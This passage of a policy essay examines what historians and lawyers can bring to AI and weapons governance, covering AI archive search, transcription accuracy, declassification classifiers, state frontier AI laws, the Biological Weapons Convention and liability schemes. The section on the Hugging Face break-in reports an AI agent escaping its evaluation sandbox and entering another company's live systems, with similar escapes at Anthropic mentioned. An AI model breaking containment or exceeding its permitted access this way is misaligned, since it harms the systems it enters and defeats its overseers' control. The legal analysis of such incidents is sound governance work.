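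History Lab AI includes CIA records from 1941 to 2005, State Department cables from the 1970s and the president's daily intelligence briefings from 1946 to 1977. These records should contain a lot about nuclear weapons and some material on biological weapons. In a six-month pilot, about 300 people tried the system in over 800 sessions, an average of fewer than three each, with 3,600 interactions in total.

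These figures come from the lab itself and measure use, not accuracy. Neither the announcement nor the slides gives the share of answers that were correct or the share of relevant documents the search found. The slides report that older historians in the pilot tended to type single keywords or names, while younger users asked full questions. Semantic search works better with more context, so the older historians, who were best able to spot a bad answer, may have been getting worse answers than the younger users.

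The lab has also collected records of the American response to COVID-19. Interviewed in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Glasberg, 2023), Connelly said the lab had hundreds of thousands of pages from state and local governments and a growing number from federal agencies. He wanted to compare what officials wrote to one another with what they told the public, much as Barry did for 1918. But the lab had trouble finding money to continue, and found it easier to get a grant to study the malicious use of language models, for which its records on weapons of mass destruction are useful.

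A team studying the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, is more cautious. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part, holds about 2 million pages of memos, emails and strategy papers that could show how officials and scientists ran one of the largest projects in biology. *Ethical considerations in utilizing artificial intelligence* (Hosseini, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team, from the institute and Northwestern University, tested its methods on about 1,000 documents, then expanded to around 20,000. Historians had often requested the documents in this larger set, so it probably favours subjects they already found interesting.

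Many people in the files never agreed to this kind of analysis. The team encoded names, addresses and similar details, and kept everything on an encrypted computer cut off from other projects. It also removed all handwriting, because handwriting can identify a person and the software that looks for private information often cannot read it. Hosseini and colleagues estimate that about a third of the documents contain some handwriting, and say that nobody yet knows how much information is lost by removing it. The loss could be serious for historians, because a handwritten note in the margin of a typed memorandum may record that someone objected to the official position.

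There seems to be no comparable archive on AI policy. The main decisions are too recent for governments to have released many files on them. Companies made many of these decisions, and freedom of information laws generally do not cover company records.

### Finding 500 documents among 5 million

Suppose a historian is searching an archive of 5 million documents for every one about accidents in weapons laboratories, and 500 are relevant. A classifier, a program that sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant, finds 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The historian then has 450 relevant documents mixed in with about 50,000 irrelevant ones.

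The classifier finds 450 of the 500 relevant documents. It also flags 1% of the other 4,999,500, which is 49,995. The historian therefore receives about 50,400 documents, of which 0.9% are relevant. The share is so low because irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms.

The classifier is still useful because it reduces the pile by 99%. But reading the remaining documents at a minute each would take about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. If a second filter had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 905 documents, 405 of them relevant. A person could read those in two or three days.

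Assuming that the two filters make independent errors is optimistic, because a report on anthrax in cattle that wrongly passed the first will probably pass the second too. Someone therefore still has to read the documents that remain. The second filter also discards another 45 relevant documents, bringing the total lost to 95.

Those losses are much harder to notice than the false alarms. After the first filter, the nearly 5 million rejected documents include 50 relevant ones, or about one in 99,000. A historian who checked a thousand rejected documents at random would almost certainly find no relevant ones and might conclude that the filter had missed nothing. A better test is to take documents already known to be relevant, such as those cited in published histories, and count how many the filter finds. This test is also imperfect, because earlier historians probably cited the documents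 that were easiest to find.

How much this matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether an official ever mentioned an accident needs one good document, and five may be plenty. But the researcher needs nearly all 500 documents to claim that officials never mentioned it, or to count how often they did.

### How accurately models read old documents

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the character error rate, which is the number of characters one must change, add or delete to correct the transcript, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation for words. A 2024 study cited in *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) reported character error rates of 5% to 7% on English manuscripts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

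Newer models do much better. Mark Humphries and his colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, on 10,000 words of English records from the same two centuries. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports a character error rate of 1.67% and a word error rate of 4.42%. Without errors in capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old handwriting, the rates fall to 0.69% and 1.33%. Human transcription services guarantee a character error rate of about 1% on legible text. *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports that a documentary editor who tried the model was impressed.

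In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries declared handwriting recognition solved and wrote that Gemini 3 had not hallucinated in his tests. Most of its remaining errors were "corrections" to the original's spelling, capitals or punctuation. These rarely change the meaning, but spelling can help a historian tell who wrote an unsigned note.

Results on other documents are less consistent. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed German patents more accurately than human research assistants in 27 of 41 files. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on characters specific to the period. In *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026), a Gemini model got 7% to 10.5% of characters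 wrong in old newspapers, while most of the small specialised models got 2% to 3% wrong. That test used single lines of print, which may have given the language model too little context to infer the characters.

A transcription can have a very low error rate and still contain a serious mistake. If a page of 2,000 characters names a prisoner as Pérez and the software writes Gómez, three characters are wrong and the error rate is 0.15%.

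*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind in records of the Uruguayan military dictatorship. The study ran 17 OCR systems on 175 typewritten pages from a microfilm archive of over 3 million. The best system had a median character error rate of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%, because it read most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. Some models replaced one person or country with another even where the print was legible, and others added names to lists. Most of the models shown one unreadable patch filled it with plausible words, despite instructions to mark such places as illegible. An invented name could do real harm, because courts and families use archives like this to establish who was a victim of the state.

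This is consistent with Humphries, since Gardella and colleagues tested different models on much worse images. They used only models that could run on their own computers, because the archive is too sensitive to send to an outside company. The same restriction would presumably apply to files about weapons. The most impressive published results may therefore come from models that researchers cannot use on the most sensitive archives.

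An imperfect transcription is often good enough for search. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes a contest for cleaning up digitised text with language models. The contest explicitly favours readable language over an exact copy because it aims to help people find things. A historian can search the cleaned text and quote from the image. Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining several systems, since older programs and newer models may make errors in different places.

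### How well models answer historians' questions

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight language models three years of Poland's final school examination in history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96%, while the average candidate scored 44%. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. However, the models did worst on the kind of question that memorising the answers should have made easy.

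The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. One question required putting sources in the order they were written. Six of the eight models got it wrong in every attempt because they compared what the texts described without considering who had written them and when. They treated the sources as facts about the world, which source criticism is meant to prevent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 got it right, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

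Some topics called for an argument against a given claim, but models often agreed with it anyway. The marking barely reflected this mistake. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side.

Research questions are harder for AI models. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected Chinese officials for about 1,300 years, along with 10,891 criteria for marking the answers, about 27 per question. On the three main types of task, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 and most scored under 20. Models were especially poor at bringing together different views and conflicting records, where none met more than 23% of the criteria.

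These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A short answer can be correct and still miss most of 27 criteria, and one model's score rose to 36 when the instructions asked for professional work. Gao and colleagues also compared the models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Historians who could consult references were far better than the models at defining terms and stating facts, but the best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning. The models' main problem here seems to have been a lack of knowledge of the subject.

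Letting the model search for sources helped less, on average, than telling it to answer as a historian. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good digitised sources. Poor search results can distract a model that would have done better without them.

The benchmark itself needs checking. DeepSeek-R1, the model that marked the answers, was also one of the 18 candidates and came second. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of historians (a correlation of 0.77), but it may have favoured its own answers. A sample question in the paper also dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781. This may be a slip in the English version only, but a team that included several historians missed it. The models tested date from 2025 and earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

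Historians spend much of their time finding their own sources in messy archives, noticing when something is missing and deciding what to look for next, but neither test required a model to do this.

### What no search can find

Connelly told Glasberg that he had worked as a historian for almost 20 years before he understood how little of the record survives. Archives hold only about 1% to 3% of the documents that the officials he studied produced. Even a perfect search of an archive would cover only that fraction.

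The surviving records are not a random sample. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), which Connelly co-wrote, explains how archivists chose which State Department records from the 1970s to keep. They kept everything on political, military and scientific subjects and discarded many records on visas, personnel and financial management. This is sensible, and it makes the loss less severe than the percentage suggests. But a hidden programme may leave its clearest traces in dull records such as staff transfers, purchases or the kind of sales brochure that Fraser found.

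Some records disappear after archivists have decided to keep them. Souza and colleagues found 128,026 cables whose text was missing from the electronic database, leaving only metadata such as the date, sender and subject. The text was missing from 22% of secret cables, compared with 6.5% of those with little or no classification. The National Archives says that the State Department lost some when moving them between computer systems and that someone deliberately deleted others.

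The gaps follow a pattern. Almost no State Department cables survive in the database for 1 to 15 December 1975, when President Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met President Suharto of Indonesia and approved his plan to invade East Timor. A paper copy of one cable about the meeting survived, and the government released it in full in 2001. Other gaps coincide with Kissinger's support for the coup in Argentina and with the Soweto uprising in South Africa, and the gaps ended when he left office. Souza and colleagues say that the data cannot show anyone's motive, and many of the missing cables still exist on microfilm.

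A chatbot with only the surviving text could give a fluent account of relations with Indonesia in 1975 without mentioning the gap in the record. Souza and colleagues found that gap by counting cables for which only the metadata was left. With fairly little effort, archive tools could do this routinely and warn users when a period they ask about has unusually few documents.

Nobody can count the records that officials never made. Later that December, Kissinger complained about a cable that seemed to confirm a breach of American law, and said, "Everything on paper will be used against me." An official with this worry may telephone instead of writing. But spoken remarks are sometimes recorded too, and this one survives because someone was taking notes.

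Other records exist but remain closed. The History Lab's collection contains no top secret cables. According to the lab's announcement, the average time between an event and the release of documents about it has risen from under 10 years in 1900 to over 40 now. If the delay stays that long, historians won't see many of the files on governments' 2026 decisions about AI until the late 2060s.

### Machines that help to release records

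One reason for the delay is that people review secret documents page by page. Connelly put the number of reviewers at about 2,000, while millions of people with security clearances produce new material every day. In 2016 the State Department estimated that it would need 75 years to review 450,000 pages of email from three of Hillary Clinton's aides.

Souza and colleagues trained a set of classifiers to identify classified cables, using nearly a million released cables from the 1970s. The classifiers used the words of each message and details such as its sender, recipient and subject. The combined system identified 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives, which seems to mean that under 11% of the cables it flagged were unclassified. That share would be much higher if classified cables were as rare as the relevant documents in the example above.

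In its slides, the lab claims 93% accuracy in predicting classification. Accuracy alone is not very informative here because only 5.3% of the released cables were marked secret, so a program that labelled every cable "not secret" would be right almost 95% of the time. The lab's figure may refer to a more even division of the cables, but the slides do not give one.

A classifier trained on officials' decisions also learns their mistakes. Souza and colleagues found hundreds of cables that the metadata wrongly listed as unclassified. The text of one, about Japanese sensitivity over American inspection of nuclear facilities, showed that it had been confidential. They also found messages that officials had sent as unclassified but experts with security clearances considered highly sensitive. As of 2016, nobody had published a controlled experiment on how often two officials agree about what to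 classify, so there was no human error rate to compare with the classifier's.

These results support using machines to decide what people should read first, which is one of the uses Souza and colleagues propose. Reviewers could quickly release the millions of documents that look harmless and spend their time on the rest. The results do not support letting machines release documents on their own. If 1,000 documents in a collection were dangerous and the classifier caught 90%, it would release the other 100, and nobody can recall a document once people have copied it.

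Releasing most diplomatic secrets would at worst cause embarrassment or damage a negotiation, but records of old weapons programmes may contain technical information that is still hazardous. The classifiers were trained on diplomatic cables, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise a dangerous laboratory procedure in a file about equipment purchases. A specialist would have to check such files. The evidence on tacit knowledge is somewhat reassuring because most novices cannot do much with written instructions alone, but it is less reassuring about people who already have the training.

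AI search also adds a danger that page-by-page review was not designed for. Documents that are harmless individually may reveal something dangerous when combined. A participant in the launch chat noted that US rules on controlled unclassified information already require officials to withhold some material for this reason. History Lab advertises that its system can find connections across millions of documents that no human researcher could discover, and the system would presumably work as well for someone with bad intentions.

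Keeping everything closed would be a poor answer. Connelly argues that secrecy makes it harder to predict and prepare for new threats, and much of what researchers know about why weapons programmes fail comes from information that was once secret. Archives can instead allow limited access. The genome team decided not to declare its files anonymous, because others might then have treated them as safe to publish. It limited Northwestern's researchers to documents that the institute had reviewed, and the institute can forbid particular uses. An archive of weapons records could reasonably be stricter, with specialists checking technical files before any model indexes them and historians working on site. This would be slower than using a public chatbot, and fewer people could check one another's conclusions.

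## Lawyers: statutes, treaties and liability

Much of lawyers' work in AI governance consists of setting the terms of laws or interpreting terms that others have set. From 1 January 2027, for example, New York and Illinois will require AI developers to report certain accidents to the state. Before either law could pass, someone had to decide which companies it would cover, which accidents would count and who could read the reports. Both states exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, so future historians of AI will find some of their best sources closed from the start.

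### Who counts as a large developer

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The engrossed bill, which may differ in details from the signed law, sets its scope through nested definitions. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if their revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

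New York's RAISE Act now uses the same numbers and nearly the same words, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The European Union sets lower thresholds and does not consider revenue. Guidelines described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treat about 10²³ operations as one sign of a general-purpose model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the strictest class, models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

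Tamarack is an invented developer with an office in Toronto and customers in New York, Chicago and Paris. It used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its model's first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its revenue last year was $320 million, and its parent company's other businesses brought in $300 million.

| Test | Tamarack's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
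| EU general-purpose model: about 10²³ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Very probably covered |
| EU systemic risk: more than 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Presumed covered |
| New York and Illinois frontier model: more than 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Covered, because later training counts |
| New York and Illinois large developer: more than $500 million | $620 million | Covered, because the parent's revenue counts |

Tamarack is a large frontier developer only because of two easily missed clauses, one on later training and one on affiliates. Without the first, its model would fall short of the threshold. Without the second, Tamarack would still be a frontier developer and would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not have to write a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. If the parent sold Tamarack in January, lawyers could argue about whether the parent's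 revenue from the previous year still counted, since neither text gives a date for deciding who is an affiliate.

Both texts also have a gap in their penalties. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. If Tamarack were independent and failed to report an incident, it would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under either clause.

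New York's revenue test is recent. As passed in 2025, the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she had agreed with legislators replaced the spending test with the revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

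Revenue is easier to check than training costs, and the new test spares small firms. But the new definition of a large developer excludes a laboratory that spends a billion dollars on training and has nothing to sell yet, which the old definition included. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, and the developer's revenue in the previous year is a poor guide to that.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. To protect the auditor's independence, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor mainly has to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework.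 An auditor could therefore find no problems at a company that follows a weak framework.

### When an escape is an incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the reporting duties. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an OpenAI agent was being evaluated on its skill at exploiting security flaws. It escaped its sandbox through an unknown flaw in the surrounding software and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

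Laws in New York and Illinois list four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California, whose law was already in force in July, uses almost the same definition. Two of the four require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported such harm at Hugging Face.

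The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agent exploited a flaw and deceived nobody. A state's lawyers could reply that escaping a sandbox unnoticed is a kind of deception. The definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, but this test was about hacking, not deceiving the developer, so the exclusion may not apply. Both readings are reasonable, but it is odd that lawyers can't be sure whether a developer has to report that its AI system broke into another company. A fifth category, for unauthorised access to other people's computers, would remove the doubt but would also lead to more reports about minor intrusions.

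In Europe, the dispute is over whether the law applies at all. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By October the office was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and similar ones at Anthropic, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the AI Act's reach.

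The companies have a good textual argument. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A separate article excludes testing before market launch, except "testing in real world conditions". An accidental escape into Hugging Face's live systems did happen in the real world, but it fits that exception poorly because the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do to gather data.

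The Commission has two possible replies. First, if the company was already selling the model it tested, the exclusion for unreleased models would not protect it. Second, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' "development" as well as their sale and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before launch. The second reply fits the theory in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, whose unnamed sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In December, those sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers, so nobody has yet established a breach.

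### Promises and laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sounds much like the Illinois law, but no court can enforce it.

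| Instrument | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | In force, with fines possible since August |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies sign it to help show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Binding | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
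| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed in September |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | None yet | A bill under revision |

A voluntary promise can still become legally enforceable. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the state can fine a large developer for not complying with its own published framework. If a company copies its White House promises into that document, breaking them becomes a violation. Both laws also forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers. This legal risk gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, for example by writing "we will consider pausing" instead of "we will pause".

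New York is preparing to enforce its law. It has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The main threat to the state laws is the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, a lawyer who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His argument is the stronger one, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a state law.

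Congress could override the states, and a clause in the FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Courts would then have to decide what "more protective" means. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than California's 15-day deadline, reported in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but it is much harder to judge whether an audit by a private firm protects people better than an inspection by a federal agency.

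### A treaty without a list

The AI statutes use numerical thresholds because they are easy to check, but a threshold that marks a dangerous model today may mark an ordinary one in a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, defines its ban by purpose instead. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, and it names no diseases. Its second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

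Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. If it makes several tons, the bacteria become illegal, because testing a vaccine doesn't require that much. The rule also covers newly invented pathogens, because it doesn't depend on a list of known ones.

The wording of Article I goes back to a British draft of 1969, before genetic engineering, and has needed no amendment to cover it. States review the convention every few years and have repeatedly confirmed that the article applies to agents altered or created by new methods. A treaty that listed banned agents would have needed new negotiations to add each new one, and any one of nearly 190 member states might have objected.

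The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, so each one has to make the ban apply to its own citizens. The United States joined in 1975 but had no general criminal law against biological weapons until 1990. Francis Boyle, a law professor at the University of Illinois, drafted that law, and he is one of the few lawyers whose personal contribution to biosecurity is easy to identify.

Broad wording also causes problems in criminal law. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar purpose test. American prosecutors once used the statute implementing that treaty to charge a woman who had put irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle, which gave the rival a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such conduct.

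A more serious weakness is that purpose is hard to see. Inspectors can count missiles, but a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks the same as one that grows them for a weapon. In the late 1990s the American government secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how to defend against it. Officials disagreed about whether this was legal. The first paragraph of Article I allows protective work with agents, but the second, on weapons, has no such exception. Defenders of the project could answer that a device built for study was not "designed" for hostile purposes. A government with worse intentions could say the same, and outsiders would have little way to tell the difference.

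The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet biological weapons programme grew enormously while the convention was in force. A state that suspects another may ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia used the complaint procedure against the United States in 2022, and the council rejected its request for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while ten members abstained.

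Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Supporters thought even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them depends on how often inspectors would catch a real programme, which nobody could estimate well. As with Baruch's plan for atomic energy, states have found it easier to agree on what to ban than on who may inspect. They set up another working group on verification in 2022.

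### DNA orders and exports

Rules for companies rely much more on lists, because a clerk filling an order cannot interpret a treaty. The main American rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA is a condition of federal funding. In a 2024 framework, the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. The rule does not bind privately funded buyers or suppliers with no federally funded customers.

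The framework also shows how quickly a list can become outdated. The framework first covered orders of at least 200 DNA letters and was due to cover orders of at least 50 by October 2026, because customers can assemble short pieces into longer ones. But in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a Biotech Act, which will have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

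In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned versions. The software that failed would have satisfied a legal duty to check orders against a fixed list, so people drafting a screening law would do better to require a level of performance and regular tests.

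Export controls combine the two approaches. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the EU, agrees on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. The lists have no legal force until each government writes them into its own law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to have controls but lets each state decide the details. Many governments add a catch-all clause, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for a weapon. The lists make routine cases quick to decide, and the catch-all clause applies something like Article I's purpose test to unlisted items.

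Controls on AI chips face a different problem of definition. Export law developed around goods that cross borders, but a Chinese company that rents computing power in another country never receives a chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to deal with this loophole. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Members of Congress were trying to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill.

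### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

The New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue, but they preserve existing rights, so someone harmed by an AI system can still bring an ordinary claim for damages. Such claims can deter carelessness, but they fail to do so for the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no court would exist after an existential catastrophe to order payment.

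Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation, normally to punish and deter, but here they would cover the risk of catastrophe that the company had run.

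Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion harm. The expected cost is 0.000001 × $10 trillion, or $10 million, and no firm could pay if the harm occurred. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, which can reach a court. If p is the chance of the catastrophe, L its cost and q the chance of the near miss, the damages D should be

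D = p × L / q = $10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

The firm then faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million. A $3 million safeguard that halves both chances saves the firm $5 million in expected damages, so it becomes worth buying. Without the punitive damages, the firm would save only on compensation for the smaller accident.

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove a one-in-a-million chance. If one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, the damages are $1 billion or $10 billion. Weil answers that courts already work with uncertain estimates, and that leaving the risk out amounts to setting it at zero. He is right on both points, but a jury choosing between two confident experts might pick almost any figure, and the threat of damages works best when a company can predict them. A regulator could publish a standard estimate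 for each type of system, which would make awards more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

The plaintiff has to show that the developer caused the smaller harm, and the developer can blame a customer, a hacker or the victim's own poor security. New York's law expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Weil would make suing easier by treating the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that the victim need not prove carelessness. Courts have not generally treated software that way.

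The court must also decide whether the accident was a near miss. An agent that escapes a test and attacks another company is plausibly a near miss for a larger loss of control, while a chatbot that gives someone bad tax advice is not. The distinction affects incentives as well as fairness. If a developer halved its visible accidents with a cheap filter that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, its expected damages would fall from $10 million to $5 million, although the danger would be the same. Weil tries to prevent this by making damages larger when the measures that would have stopped the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. In principle that solves the problem, but it requires the court to make another very difficult estimate.

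Liability deters a firm less if the firm cannot pay the full judgment. A firm with assets of $200 million can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment has an expected cost to it of $2 million instead of the intended $10 million. Weil would require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that must pay the judgment has reason to inspect the firm's precautions and to charge more if they are inadequate. But several large insurers asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, so cover on this scale may be scarce. If no insurer offers affordable cover, a strict requirement would amount to a ban. Supporters might consider that the correct result, but insurers may also refuse a risk merely because they have no data on it.

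American constitutional law is perhaps the hardest obstacle. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the near miss did $5 million of damage, Weil's $1 billion is 200 times as much. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful because the court upheld a $10 million award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a global catastrophe would be outside it. A statute that made the sum a charge payable to the state might avoid some of these limits, and would let legislators set the formula beforehand.

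The scheme also does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. For a danger that comes without warning, a lawyer would have to rely on licences, inspections or a ban instead.

Europe has taken a more modest approach. The Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for harm that has already happened, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

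### Should an AI agent obey the law?

All these laws apply to people and companies, so the agent that broke into Hugging Face had no legal duties, although a person who did the same on purpose would probably have committed a crime. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have already noticed this problem, and they define catastrophic risk to include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

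O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to refuse to break a central set of laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, even at a user's request. They would give agents legal duties without rights, so that lawyers could say an agent had broken the law without treating it as a person. They argue that making users liable is not enough, because some users expect to escape punishment or are powerful enough not to fear it.

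O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments using AI agents. An official who wants to do something illegal normally needs other people's help, and soldiers, clerks and police officers can refuse. An obedient AI workforce would remove that check. They therefore suggest that governments should not use agents in important roles until the agents have been shown to follow the law. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, because it keeps an existing safeguard and does not depend on AI systems having better values than people.

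*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme for making AI systems comply with legal rules, applying lawyers' methods of interpretation to cases that a written instruction does not settle, and using legal structures as models. For example, an agent that acts for a user resembles a trustee or an employee, and courts have spent centuries deciding what trustees and employees may do without asking.

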